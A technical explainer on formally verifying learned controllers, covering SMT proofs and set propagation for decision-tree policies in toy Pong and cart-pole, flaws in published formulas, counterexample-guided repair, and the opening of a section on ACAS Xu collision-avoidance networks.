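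For toy Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes, made up of 15 questions and 16 leaves. The network had kept the ball in play for the maximum of 250 steps in all 50 test games, and the tree also played perfectly.

A controller can get scores this high and still have a fault. One that loses 5.8% of its games still has a 5% chance of playing 50 without a loss. Test games may also start from only a few kinds of state. In an independent reproduction of Bastani and colleagues' work, every game starts with the ball in the middle of the screen and the paddle at the centre of the bottom edge.

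### A ball that always comes back

The property to prove is that the controller never loses, however long the game lasts. An unrolled formula covers only finitely many steps, so Bastani and colleagues looked for something that repeats. They define Y₀ as the set of states in which the ball is in the upper half of the screen, with y between 10 and 20. They then prove that a ball starting in Y₀ is back in Y₀ within

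t_max = ⌈2 · 20 / 1⌉ = 40 steps,

which is enough time for the slowest ball to cross the whole screen and return.

A ball that gets past the paddle never comes back, so a return to the upper half shows that the paddle hit the ball every time it came down. The state at the moment of return is again in Y₀, so the same proof applies to it and to every later return. The inductive invariant is Y₀ together with all the states the game passes through on the way back to it. Y₀ alone is not an inductive invariant, unlike the thermostat's interval, because the ball keeps leaving it.

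The argument depends on the minimum vertical speed. Without it, a ball could fall arbitrarily slowly, and no fixed number of steps would be enough. Bounces conserve speed, so the minimum only has to hold at the start.

Y₀ must also leave the paddle's position free. Games may begin with the paddle at the centre, but when the ball returns, the paddle can be wherever the last rally left it. If Y₀ required a central paddle, the state after the first rally would usually lie outside Y₀, and the proof would cover only one rally. The ball's horizontal position and velocity must be free for the same reason.

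This freedom makes the claim very hard to satisfy. Suppose the ball is at the right edge at height 10, falling straight down at 2 units per step, and the paddle's centre is at the far left. The ball reaches the bottom in five steps, so the paddle must move more than 26 units in that time. No controller can manage this unless the paddle can move more than 5 units per step.

Bastani and colleagues do not give the paddle's speed. According to a calculation in the reproduction, it must be at least 1.5 units per step for the game to be winnable from the centre. At that speed, the claim is false for Y₀ as printed, whatever the controller does. They did obtain a proof, so either their paddle was much faster or the set they verified was smaller than the one they describe. If the set was smaller, the argument for endless play holds only if the ball always returns to that set.

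### Two simplifications

Bastani and colleagues shorten the formula by starting only from states in which the ball is falling, and by requiring only that it is rising at some later step, without following it back to the upper half.

Both changes are sound. A ball rising in the upper half soon bounces off the top and is then falling while still in the upper half. Only the paddle can make a falling ball rise, so a ball that is rising again has been hit, and it will reach the upper half because nothing blocks it.

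The negated property now asks for a start with these features:

- the ball is in the upper half and falling,
- each of the next 40 states follows from the one before,
- the ball is still falling in every one of them.

Twenty steps would be enough for this version, because a ball that starts at most 20 units up and falls more than 1 unit per step reaches the bottom by step 20.

The wording also covers losses in which the ball is never at exactly y = 0. Bastani and colleagues define a loss as y = 0 with the paddle elsewhere, but a ball that moves in steps can jump from a height of 1 to −0.8. A solver that checked only for y = 0 would miss that loss.

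### The printed formula and the correct one

The controller and the game are both piecewise linear, so the closed loop is too. Let S₁ to S_k be the pieces, and let f_i be the linear formula that gives the next state on piece S_i. The solver needs a constraint φ_t that allows s_t to follow s_{t−1} only if the game really works that way. Bastani and colleagues print it as a list of implications joined by "or":

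φ_t = (s_{t−1} ∈ S₁ ⇒ s_t = f₁(s_{t−1})) or … or (s_{t−1} ∈ S_k ⇒ s_t = f_k(s_{t−1})).

With two or more pieces, this constraint is always true. An "or" of implications is true if any one of them is true, and an implication is true whenever its "if" part is false. A state in one piece makes the "if" part false for all the others, so at least one implication is true.

The thermostat shows the consequence. In this form its constraint would be

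(x ≤ 20 ⇒ x′ = 0.9x + 4) or (x > 20 ⇒ x′ = 0.9x + 1).

If x = 19 and x′ = 500, the left implication is false, but the right one is true because 19 is not above 20. The formula therefore allows the room to go from 19 to 500 degrees in one step.

In Pong, the solver could likewise choose any 40 states in which the ball is falling, whether or not they form a game, so the negated property would be satisfiable for every controller, including a perfect one. A reviewer of the paper by Bastani and colleagues asked about this, and someone who reproduced the work found that the proof works only with "and" in place of "or". The error is almost certainly only in the printed formula, because Bastani and colleagues report two proofs that this formula could not have produced.

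There are two correct forms. One joins the implications with "and":

φ_t = (s_{t−1} ∈ S₁ ⇒ s_t = f₁(s_{t−1})) and … and (s_{t−1} ∈ S_k ⇒ s_t = f_k(s_{t−1})).

The other keeps the "or" and replaces each implication with an "and":

φ_t = (s_{t−1} ∈ S₁ and s_t = f₁(s_{t−1})) or … or (s_{t−1} ∈ S_k and s_t = f_k(s_{t−1})).

The two forms are equivalent if every state lies in exactly one piece. If an engineer makes a mistake at a boundary, they produce opposite errors. Suppose the thermostat's rules say "on if x ≤ 20" and "off if x ≥ 20". At exactly 20 degrees, the implications require x′ to be both 22 and 19. This is impossible, so the solver discards this start and would miss any failure there. The second form allows either value, which could at worst produce a spurious counterexample.

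If instead neither rule covers 20 degrees, the implications allow any x′, and the second form is the one that hides failures. Both mistakes can occur in the part of the formula that people write by hand, but not in a decision tree's own splits, because each "no" branch covers exactly the cases that the "yes" branch doesn't.

### Writing down the game

Bastani and colleagues do not give the piecewise equations for their game. Here is one way to write the vertical motion, where w = y + v_y is the height the ball would reach if nothing were in its way.

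| Situation | Condition | Next height | Next vertical velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounce off the top | w > 20 | 40 − w | −v_y |
| Free flight | 0 < w ≤ 20 | w | v_y |
| Bounce off the paddle | w ≤ 0, y > 0, x_p − 4 < x < x_p + 4 | −w | −v_y |
| Miss | w ≤ 0, y > 0, and x ≤ x_p − 4 or x ≥ x_p + 4 | w | v_y |
| Already lost | w ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 | w | v_y |

The bottom row is easy to forget, but without it and the condition y > 0 in the two rows above, a paddle that arrived late could hit a ball that had already fallen past it. The solver might then prove that the controller never loses, but the proof would apply to a version of the game that allows these late hits.

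The table contains six polyhedra, because a miss can be to the left or to the right of the paddle. The horizontal motion has three, for the two walls and free flight, and the tree has 16 leaves. Combining these gives up to 16 · 3 · 6 = 288 pieces per step. The reproduction avoids building these combinations by using one set of implications for the controller, which determines only the paddle's next position, and another for the ball. If the ball's horizontal and vertical motion are also separated, 16 + 3 + 6 = 25 implications per step are enough, or 1,000 for 40 steps (not counting the points where the paddle stops at the edge of the screen).

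Unrolling copies the controller as well as the state. According to *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees*, this can make the problem intractable when the controller is a neural network. Forty copies of the tree have 1,240 nodes in total, while 40 copies of the original 600-neuron network would have 24,000 neurons.

### The losing start and two repairs

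Bastani and colleagues gave the negated property to the SMT solver Z3, which found it satisfiable, meaning that the tree had a losing start despite its perfect score. When the ball begins near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillates from side to side and may miss it.

They examined the counterexample by hand and found two separate repairs:

- They identified a region of states in which the tree's action was clearly poor. They added a new question at the top of the tree, so that states in this region now lead to a safer action.
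- They left the tree alone and lengthened the paddle by one unit, from 8 to 9, so that L = 4.5.

Either repair could have introduced new failures or left others in place, so they ran the solver again on each repaired system. Both times it found the negated property unsatisfiable, which proves that the repaired system never loses the modelled game. Each check took just under 5 seconds. The reproduction's check, on a considerably larger tree, took about 38 seconds on a 2021 laptop.

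Lengthening the paddle is the less useful repair outside a game, because it makes the task easier and, for a real machine, would mean changing the hardware. A reviewer of the paper by Bastani and colleagues asked why anyone would prefer this repair to changing the controller. The added question changes only the controller, but someone had to find the faulty region and choose a better action.

Bastani and colleagues left automatic repair for later work. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, automate it for controllers that divide the state space into boxes and assign one action to each. Their procedure, ReachECO, computes which states the system can reach and, if any are unsafe, searches for a different action that keeps the system safe. Changing the last action before the failure may be too late, as when a car is already going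 too fast to stop, so the procedure goes back one step at a time until an alternative works. It then changes the action only in the affected boxes, whereas retraining, the approach of König and colleagues, can change the controller anywhere and so introduce new failures.

ReachECO repaired controllers on three benchmarks. Kresse and colleagues prove that it always terminates, but it can do so without repairing the controller. It also overestimates the set of reachable states, so it may change an action that would never have caused a failure.

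The original neural network did not fail from the start that Z3 found for the tree, so the fault probably arose when VIPER replaced the network with a tree. This does not show that the network is safer than the tree, because Bastani and colleagues verified only the tree and say they have no way of knowing whether the network fails from some other start. The evidence for the network is a record of 50 good games, rather than a proof like the one for the repaired tree.

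Both proofs need exact formulas for the game. Bastani and colleagues had none for Atari Pong, so they could not attempt the same proof there. The reviewer who asked about the paddle considered this requirement a serious limitation, since real problems typically lack a full model. Bastani and colleagues replied that models exist for most real-world robots, including the walking robot ATLAS. Those models are approximations, though, unlike the rules of toy Pong, which are exact by definition.

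### Reading an assignment as a game

For Pong with 40 steps, a counterexample from Z3 is a complete record of a lost game. It gives the values of the five state variables at the start (index 0) and after each step, for a total of 205 numbers.

Bastani and colleagues do not print their example, so I constructed one with the same kind of fault. Suppose the paddle moves 2 units per step and, when the ball is near the right edge (x > 28), the tree moves the paddle right if x_p ≤ 27.5 and left otherwise. The solver returns a ball at x = 29.8 and y = 10, falling straight down at 1.8 units per step, with the paddle's centre at x_p = 27.7.

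| Step | Ball height | Paddle centre | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 27.7 | left |
| 1 | 8.2 | 25.7 | right |
| 2 | 6.4 | 27.7 | left |
| 3 | 4.6 | 25.7 | right |
| 4 | 2.8 | 27.7 | left |
| 5 | 1 | 25.7 | right |
| 6 | −0.8 | 27.7 | game over |

The paddle swings back and forth across 27.5. When the ball arrives, the paddle's centre is at 25.7, so it covers the bottom from 21.7 to 29.7 and misses the ball by 0.1. One step earlier the paddle was at 27.7, and it would have hit the ball if it had stayed there, so the tree's policy caused this loss. From some other starts, no controller moving the paddle 2 units per step could reach the ball in time.

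An engineer should replay the losing start in the actual game before changing anything. The formulas above use the paddle's position before it moves to decide whether it hits the ball. If the game's program moves the paddle first, the ball in this example bounces. If the counterexample does not reproduce, the formulas and the program disagree, so a proof based on those formulas would not apply to the program either.

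### From one failure to a region of failures

A single losing start has zero volume, but neighbouring starts usually lose in the same way. The engineer can find them by fixing the leaf that the tree used at each step and the row of the table that applied to the ball. The constraints then contain no "or"s, and every later state is a linear function of the start, so every condition along the way becomes a linear inequality in the five starting values.

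In the example, the paddle's centre alternates between x_p and x_p − 2, and after t steps the ball is at x + t·v_x and y + t·v_y. The conditions are:

- The paddle keeps alternating: 27.5 < x_p ≤ 29.5.
- The ball stays right of 28 for the first five steps and does not reach the wall in six: x + t·v_x > 28 for t from 0 to 5, and x + t·v_x ≤ 30 for t from 1 to 6.
- The ball arrives on the sixth step: y + 5v_y > 0 and y + 6v_y ≤ 0.
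- The paddle misses: x + 5v_x ≥ (x_p − 2) + 4.

Together with the limits on the starting region, these inequalities define a polyhedron that contains exactly the losing starts that follow these branches. For example, if the ball falls straight down at 1.8 units per step, the polyhedron contains every start with a ball height from 10 to 10.8, 27.5 < x_p ≤ x − 2, and x ≤ 30. These starts include balls up to half a unit from the wall, whereas the solver had returned only a single point.

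Lengthening the paddle to L = 4.5 removes this failure. The last condition becomes x + 5v_x ≥ x_p + 2.5. The ball cannot be further right than 30, so x_p would have to be at most 27.5, but the first condition requires it to be greater than 27.5, so the polyhedron is empty. Other sequences of branches may still lead to a loss, so the solver has to check the whole formula again.

### When failures are common

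In toy Pong, one repair removed every failure. *Polytopic Trees for Verification of Learning-Based Controllers* (Sadraddini, Shen and Bastani, 2019) objects that this is unusual. In many robot control problems, counterexamples are abundant and the safe starts form a complicated shape. A solver that checks one region at a time then keeps returning "satisfiable", and the engineer still does not know which starts are safe.

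They therefore propose to map the safe and unsafe regions directly. In their setting, a start is safe if the system reaches a goal region, and unsafe if it leaves a set of permitted states. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random state that is not yet on the map.
2. Simulate the system from there until it reaches the goal, leaves the permitted states or enters a region already on the map. If none of these happens within a time limit, discard the run.
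3. Widen the trajectory into a sequence of polytopes (bounded polyhedra), one per time step, such that each maps into the next and the last lies inside the region that the simulation reached.
4. Add these polytopes to the map as safe or unsafe, according to where the simulation ended.

Each polytope points to the one that follows it in time, so the map consists of trees rooted at the goal and at the forbidden states. The algorithm only has to follow a new trajectory until it reaches a branch already in the map, instead of all the way to the goal.

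Widening the trajectory works by fixing the branches, as in the Pong example. Sadraddini and colleagues describe the polytope at time t by a centre c_t and a matrix G_t, which stretches and rotates a basic shape such as a cube. As long as the whole polytope lies in one linear piece, where the next state is A_t·s + b_t, the next polytope has

c_{t+1} = A_t·c_t + b_t and G_{t+1} = A_t·G_t.

The requirement that each polytope stay inside its piece is also linear, so a linear program can choose the shapes. The goal is to make the starting polytope as large as possible, but volume is not linear, so the program maximizes the sum of the diagonal entries of G₀ as a simple substitute. The resulting polytope is usually smaller than the full polyhedron of starts that follow the same branches, but the size of its description does not grow with the number of inequalities.

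Every classification on the map is correct for the model. Sadraddini and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions about the sampling and the size of the polytopes, the map eventually covers all safe and unsafe states except boundaries, with probability 1. After any finite number of rounds, some states may remain unclassified, and these could include failures.

One test of the algorithm used a pendulum that a motor must keep upright next to a springy wall. Its state has two variables, the angle and the angular velocity. Decision trees from VIPER handled contact with the wall very well. They did badly when the pendulum leaned away from the wall and moved slowly, because a tree with constant actions at its leaves could not carry out the manoeuvre needed to reach the goal. A yes-or-no check of the whole state space would have rejected these trees without showing where they can be trusted.

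The maps of two small neural networks were also surprising. One had a thin strip of unsafe states in the middle of a large safe region. The other had a patch that the algorithm never classified. Sadraddini and colleagues examined the controller's behaviour there and found that the pendulum kept bouncing off the wall, neither reaching the goal nor leaving the permitted states.

These networks were poor controllers to begin with. The network used as the model for the trees was too large for the algorithm, so Sadraddini and colleagues trained much smaller ones. Size is a problem because each polytope must fit inside a single linear piece, and a neural network can have so many tiny pieces that the map needs an enormous number of polytopes. Each linear program took less than 0.1 seconds on average for the largest network they verified. However, they give no results for systems with more than two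 state variables, so their suggestion that the method could work for large problems is untested.

### Excluding a region and asking again

An SMT solver can also map the failing starts if the engineer runs it repeatedly. After each counterexample, the engineer computes the polyhedron of failures around it and adds the condition that the start must lie outside. In the Pong example, this condition is a single clause requiring at least one of the polyhedron's inequalities to be false: x_p ≤ 27.5, or x_p > x + 5v_x − 2, and so on. The solver then searches for a different failure. When it returns "unsatisfiable", the excluded polyhedra contain all the failing starts, and every other start in the region is safe.

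The process must end, because each polyhedron contains all the failures for its sequence of branches, so no sequence can come up twice. But it could take too long to be practical, since 288 pieces and 40 steps allow up to 288⁴⁰ sequences, or about 10⁹⁸. Excluding regions is practical when failures fall into a few groups. Random sampling is probably the better choice when failures are widespread and a partial map is enough.

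Excluding the failing starts is not enough to prove that the controller never loses the ball. The Pong proof covers endless play because the ball always returns to Y₀, where the same proof applies again. If the engineer removes some states from Y₀, a ball from one of the remaining starts could return to a removed state and be lost in the next rally. The formula would have to require a return to the reduced set, which means following the ball all the way back up to see where the paddle is by then. Starts that lead back to a removed state would then become counterexamples, and the engineer would have to remove them too. The set could keep shrinking for many rounds and might end up empty.

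## Cart-pole: what a ten-step proof covers

The rules of toy Pong are piecewise linear by design. The equations for a pole on a cart contain sines, cosines and a squared velocity, which a solver for linear inequalities cannot handle. Bastani and colleagues verified a cart-pole controller by simplifying the equations and limiting the proof to ten time steps.

The state has four variables: the cart's position x and velocity v, and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω. At each step the controller pushes the cart left (a = −1) or right (a = 1). Bastani and colleagues trained a neural network to drive the cart to the right while keeping the pole up. VIPER then turned the network into a tree with one decision node and two leaves. The tree achieved the maximum score of 200 steps.

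The property is that if all four variables start between −0.05 and 0.05, the pole never leans further than some limit y₀. Bastani and colleagues proved this only for the first ten steps, using a linear approximation of the true equations, s_{t+1} = A·s_t + B·a_t. A tree with two leaves allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of pushes over ten steps. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to show that none of them takes the pole from an allowed start past y₀.

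### An "and" where an implication belongs

Bastani and colleagues print the property as

ψ = (s₀ ∈ S₀) and |φ(s_t)| ≤ y₀ for every t,

where S₀ is the set of allowed starts and φ(s) is the pole's lean in state s. The solver works on the negation, which is

s₀ ∉ S₀ or |φ(s_t)| > y₀ for some t.

Any state outside S₀ satisfies this. A cart that starts one metre from the centre would count as a counterexample even if the pole stayed perfectly upright, so every controller would fail the check. The property needs an implication: if s₀ ∈ S₀, then |φ(s_t)| ≤ y₀ for every t. Its negation is

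s₀ ∈ S₀ and |φ(s_t)| > y₀ for some t,

which only a fall from an allowed start can satisfy. As with the Pong formula, the mistake is almost certainly only in print, because Z3 found the negated property unsatisfiable.

### A fifth of a second

Schilling and colleagues' cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten steps last 0.2 seconds and a full test run of 200 steps lasts four seconds.

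Ten steps are enough to catch a very bad controller. In the standard version of the task, the controller pushes a 1-kilogram cart with a force of 10 newtons, and the pole weighs 0.1 kilograms. Close to upright, the pole's angular acceleration is about 15.8θ − 14.6a. If the controller always pushes the same way, a pole that starts upright and at rest leans by 0.215 radians after nine steps, past the benchmark's limit of 0.2094 radians (12 degrees). But a controller that drops the pole at step 30 would pass a ten-step check.

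A longer horizon makes the formula much harder to solve. With two leaves, 200 steps allow 2²⁰⁰ sequences of pushes, or about 10⁶⁰. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, unrolled cart-pole for small neural networks and for decision trees that compute exactly the same actions. Their solver finished none of the problems with horizons longer than ten steps within 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours). Those trees reproduce whole networks and are probably much larger than the three-node tree, so a longer proof might well be possible for the smaller tree.

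### An error term for the curves

The other gap is between the linear model and the actual pole. Bastani and colleagues say the approximation is good as long as the pole's lean is small. That is reasonable, but it doesn't bound the error, so the pole could fall even if the model stays safe.

In the standard benchmark, the exact angular acceleration is

(9.8 sin θ − p cos θ) / (2/3 − cos²θ / 22), with p = (10a + 0.05ω² sin θ) / 1.1.

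The linear version replaces sin θ with θ and cos θ with 1, and drops the term with ω². In the region where |θ| ≤ 0.2 radians and |ω| ≤ 2 radians per second, the linear and exact versions differ most at the corners. At θ = 0.2, ω = 2 and a = −1, the exact angular acceleration is 17.37 and the linear one is 17.76, a difference of 0.39. Over a step of 0.02 seconds, this changes ω by less than 0.008.

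To make the proof sound, the engineer adds an unknown error e to each step:

ω′ = ω + 0.02 · (15.8θ − 14.6a) + e, with −0.008 ≤ e ≤ 0.008.

The cart's velocity needs its own error term. Everything in the formula is still linear, and the solver may choose any e within the bounds. If the solver finds that no choice leads to a fall, the real pole does not fall either, because the real errors are among the choices. The bounds hold only inside the region, so the formula must also count leaving the region as a failure.

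Because of this approximation, the solver may report a *spurious counterexample*, a failure that exists in the approximate model but not in the real system. The real error depends on the state and nearly vanishes when the pole is upright, but the solver can set e to 0.008 at every step, which acts like a constant nudge in one direction. For a fixed sequence of pushes, these errors move the pole by only 0.007 radians in ten steps but by about 0.55 radians in fifty, because the pole accelerates more the further it leans. A controller that reacts to the lean would correct much of this, but a slightly wrong state can still fall on the other side of a split in the tree and lead to a different push.

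If the pole stays up when an engineer simulates a reported failure with the exact equations, the bounds were too loose. Bastani and colleagues suggest replacing the single approximation with piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds. For angles from 0 to 0.2, for example, sin θ lies between 0.993θ and θ. Both bounds equal 0 at θ = 0, whereas a constant error term would still allow nonzero values there. Dividing the region into more pieces tightens the bounds, but each piece adds another "or" to the formula at every step.

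### Following boxes and zonotopes

An unrolled formula describes all the steps at once. *Set propagation* instead computes the set of states that the system can reach after one step, then the set it can reach after two, and so on. VESPA, the program by König and colleagues, does this for decision trees. It starts from one four-dimensional box, the same [−0.05, 0.05]⁴ as in the 2018 proof, and repeats four operations:

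1. Cut each box along the tree's splits, so that every piece has a single action.
2. For each piece, compute the lowest and highest possible next value of every coordinate. These values define a new box that contains all the next states.
3. Discard any box that lies inside another box with the same action.
4. Check whether any remaining box extends beyond the safety limits.

Cutting is exact because each split compares one coordinate with a constant, which divides the box into two boxes. The second operation usually makes the set too large because a box cannot represent how its coordinates depend on each other.

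Suppose an object has a position between 0 and 1 and a velocity between 0 and 1. It moves for one step, reverses its velocity and moves for another step, which returns it to its starting position, between 0 and 1. Boxes give a position between 0 and 2 after the first step but lose the link between position and velocity. The second step therefore subtracts any velocity between 0 and 1 from any position between 0 and 2. The result runs from −1 to 2, three times as wide as the true range.

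A *zonotope* keeps this link. It consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁ to g_m, and contains every point

c + β₁g₁ + … + β_m g_m, with each β between −1 and 1.

In two dimensions, a zonotope is a polygon that looks the same after half a turn, such as a parallelogram. The program computes a linear step exactly by transforming the centre and each vector, and the object in the example ends up between 0 and 1. But a split can cut a parallelogram into a triangle and a five-sided piece. Neither is a zonotope, so the program has to enclose each piece in a larger zonotope.

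König and colleagues use boxes for cart-pole, where the controller changes its action often and cuts are frequent. They use zonotopes for the problem of a car in a valley, where the car's position and velocity are closely linked.

| | One SMT formula | Boxes | Zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact for | linear steps and splits | splits | linear steps |
| Overestimates | curved dynamics, through the error terms | most steps | pieces cut by a split, and curved dynamics |
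| Growth over T steps, for a tree with L leaves | formula grows in proportion to T, with up to Lᵀ sequences to rule out | up to Lᵀ boxes to store | up to Lᵀ zonotopes to store |
| Result of a failed check | one start and its full trajectory | a region that crosses the limit, with the step and the recent actions | the same as for boxes |

The worst case grows equally fast in all three columns. An SMT solver can rule out many sequences with one learned clause, while set propagation never creates the sequences that no box can follow. If a solver times out on a 100-step formula, it has proved nothing about that formula and the engineer has to try a shorter one, whereas set propagation that runs out of memory at step 90 has already proved the earlier steps.

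But overestimates accumulate because each set is computed from the one before. Marzari and colleagues report the same problem for neural network controllers, where the results become more conservative as the horizon grows.

Chang and colleagues combine the two methods. They unroll the system for only one or two steps, use the solver to find a rectangle that contains all the reachable states, and start again from that rectangle. This extended their cart-pole analysis to 25 steps, while the single formula could not get past ten. For a car in a valley, the combined method ran up to 21 times faster on the trees than on the equivalent networks, but for cart-pole it was at most twice as fast.

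### Six good trees and their later falls

König and colleagues trained 21 decision trees with VIPER and 32 with SYMPOL, which trains a tree directly by reinforcement learning. From each group they took three with an average score of at least 490 out of 500. In this version of the task, a run fails if the pole leans more than 0.2094 radians or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre.

VESPA proved all six trees safe for ten steps and none for 200. König and colleagues then simulated 100 million random starts to look for real failures. They found failures before step 200 in 20 of the 21 VIPER trees, including two of the three with high scores. One of these two fails from only 12 of the starts, so a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a start. König and colleagues report no failure for the other four high-scoring trees, which may or may not be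 safe.

They say that their results confirm the ten-step proof by Bastani and colleagues. They did confirm the same kind of result, but for new trees and a different property. The 2018 controller learned to drive to the right, so it would presumably leave the permitted track eventually, which VESPA counts as a failure. The six trees show that a controller can pass a ten-step proof, score almost perfectly and still drop the pole or leave the track within four seconds.

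It is less clear how many of VESPA's reported failures are real. In a single step, the boxes exceed the exact result by a median of at most 0.02% of its width. Over many steps, however, a box that slightly overlaps a neighbouring leaf produces an extra piece with the wrong action. König and colleagues argue that this effect must be absent or small, because training on the reported failures improves the controllers. But a state from which the controller only nearly fails could be just as useful for training.

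Their appendix has more direct evidence. For 18 trees, they took the part of the starting region that led to the first reported failure, divided it into 16 smaller boxes and checked each one separately. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes got past the step of the reported failure. Those failures were therefore spurious at that step, although real ones may follow later. The number of verified steps thus understates how long a controller is safe.

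### Training on the failures

VESPA uses the failures it finds to retrain the controller. By the time a box crosses the safety limit, the controller can no longer save the pole, so VESPA traces the box back ten steps through its recorded actions. Half of the new training runs start from these earlier regions, and the other half from ordinary starts. VESPA verifies the retrained tree and keeps it only if the proof reaches at least as far as before.

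König and colleagues compared this with the same loop using only ordinary starts. They ran each version 48 times, on 24 trees that had failed their first check. They excluded 13 training runs because the verifier ran out of memory before finding a failure in the resulting tree, so the averages below do not describe cart-pole trees in general.

| | Before retraining | With counterexamples | With ordinary starts only |
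|---|---|---|---|
| Verified steps, mean | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Score out of 500, mean | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Runs that ended at the memory limit | – | 40 of 48 | 26 of 48 |

Counterexamples made early progress much faster. With them, the mean reached 85.1 steps after two rounds instead of ten. The final difference is only 7.5 steps, but the memory limit stopped most of the runs with counterexamples, so their true gain may be larger. No tree passed the full 200 steps.

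The retrained trees also scored worse. König and colleagues suggest this is because training runs ended at step 200, while the score counts 500 steps. If so, the trees learned to survive for as long as the proof required and became less reliable afterwards.

Their other task was Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to swing back and forth in a valley until it can climb out. The property is that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position in the benchmark. König and colleagues divided the starting positions into 16,384 slices and checked each one separately. None of the 12 original trees passed, and on average VESPA could prove the property for 55.7% of the slices. Retraining with counterexamples produced a fully verified tree in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 of 60 when retraining without them. This time the average score rose from 84 to 92 with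 either method.

Most of the benefit on Mountain Car therefore came from repeatedly retraining and verifying. The seven-run advantage from counterexamples is small enough that chance could explain much of it. Nearly all the failed proofs reflected real controller failures. In a separate test with wider slices, 98.6% of the slices without a proof contained a simulated run that missed the goal. Mountain Car is easier to check precisely, because its starts vary in only one coordinate, which the engineer can slice very finely.

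### Failures between time steps

Checking only at the time steps can miss a failure that begins and ends between two of them. Suppose a drone must stay within 1 metre of its path, and its position is checked every second. If its distance from the path t seconds after one check is 0.9 + 0.8t − 0.8t² metres, it is 0.9 metres away at both that check and the next, but 1.1 metres away halfway between them.

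For cart-pole, this gap is small. The angular acceleration is at most about 18 radians per second squared within the region used above. Between two checks 0.02 seconds apart, the lean can therefore exceed the larger of the two measured values by at most 18 · 0.02² / 8 = 0.0009 radians. Lowering the permitted lean by 0.001 radians would cover this excess. A system with a longer interval between decisions would need a larger correction.

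Schilling and colleagues avoid the gap by computing all the states the system passes through, including those between decisions. They represent each set of states with a *Taylor model*, a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the remaining error. For example, x² − x + 1 with an error between −0.5 and 0.5 describes a curved band. Because time is one of the polynomial's variables, evaluating the model over a whole control period gives a set that contains every state along the way. At the end of the period, the program cuts the set along the tree's splits, usually after enclosing it in a box.

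They applied this to a cart-pole decision tree with two tests. The tree pushes left if θ ≤ −0.014 or ω ≤ −0.201, and right otherwise. The program took less than a minute on a laptop to prove that the pole's lean never exceeds 0.06. The paper gives this limit in degrees, but the equations use radians. Unlike the 2018 proof, which was for a different tree, this one uses the nonlinear equations and holds for unlimited time.

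A *fixpoint check* removes the time limit. At the start of each control period, the program tests whether the current set lies inside the sets from the start of earlier periods. If it does, nothing new can happen on that branch, and if every branch ends this way, the program has found all the states the system can ever reach. These states form an inductive invariant, like the thermostat's interval, except that the program found it by following the system forward. K-induction and certificate functions can also give proofs without a time limit.

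A fixpoint check may never succeed. Schilling and colleagues prove that safety without a time limit is undecidable for tree controllers, even with very simple dynamics. Their first attempt to verify a cart-pole controller that has to swing the pole up from hanging also failed. In their experience, the number of nodes in the tree matters less than how often a set straddles a split. Such straddling may be why the VESPA proofs run out of memory, since König and colleagues describe their cart-pole trees as switching actions frequently.

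Larger trees can be verified if few sets are cut. Schilling and colleagues took at most 6.5 minutes to verify a tree with 177 nodes that steers a drone with six state variables through a corridor. An earlier verification of the neural network that this tree imitates had to divide the starting states into 16 parts, each of which took between 10 and 59 minutes.

### Ensembles of trees and predicate abstraction

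Some controllers are *tree ensembles*, which score each action by adding up the outputs of several trees and then take the action with the highest score. Thirty trees with 16 leaves each have up to 16³⁰ (about 10³⁶) combinations of leaves, so cutting sets along every split quickly becomes impractical.

In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues group the states instead. They start with a list of yes-or-no questions about the state, called *predicates*, and treat all states with the same answers as one abstract state. For each pair of abstract states, a solver checks whether the controller can move the system from some state in the first to some state in the second. If no chain of such moves leads from a start state to an unsafe state, the controller is safe for any number of steps.

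The thermostat with a threshold of 20 needs three abstract states: "cool" for temperatures from 18 to 20, "warm" for those above 20 and up to 22, and "out" for everything else. A cool room moves to between 20.2 and 22, which is warm. A warm room moves to between 19 and 20.8, which is cool or warm. Neither leads out, so the controller is safe forever.

With the faulty threshold of 20.01, the method can report a spurious failure. The room again starts between 20.9 and 21 degrees, which is warm. Some warm temperatures, such as 20.005, lead out of the range, so the abstraction contains a one-step path from the start to "out", although the room's real next temperature is in range. The program removes this path by adding a predicate, such as x ≤ 20.01, that separates the starting temperatures from the faulty ones. A longer path remains because some temperatures above 20.01 lead to the faulty strip,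 so the program has to check that path and may have to refine again.

Jain and colleagues answer the solver queries with Veritas, a program designed for tree ensembles. Veritas accepts only boxes as constraints, so they encode other linear inequalities as extra trees that heavily penalize any state violating them. Veritas was at least ten times faster than Z3 or the optimization program Gurobi on all but the smallest problems. The ensembles were also usually much faster to verify than the neural networks they had learned from, often by orders of magnitude.

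One of their tests used a model of a small wheeled robot that senses distances with lasers and must not drive into a wall. Its sensor readings change nonlinearly, so the model allows a range of readings after each move. As with the error term for cart-pole, a proof of safety also holds for the robot, but a reported collision may be spurious. The program found a path to a collision for one neural network, but it proved that the tree ensembles trained to imitate that network were safe. In the last step before the wall, the ensembles turn instead of driving forward. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence of training, since the ensembles were not rewarded for differing from the network.

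## Aircraft collision avoidance: neural networks checked one decision at a time

A decision tree with 16 leaves has 16 linear pieces, while even a small neural network can have millions. Most verification tools for neural networks therefore leave out the system being controlled and check only whether a single decision by the network can be bad for any state in a given region. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification and consider its tools the most mature in the field. The standard test problem comes from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft.

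### Forty-five networks and a head-on encounter

The prototype originally stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. To save space, its developers trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table. Each network receives five numbers:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet,
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians,
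- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians,
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second.

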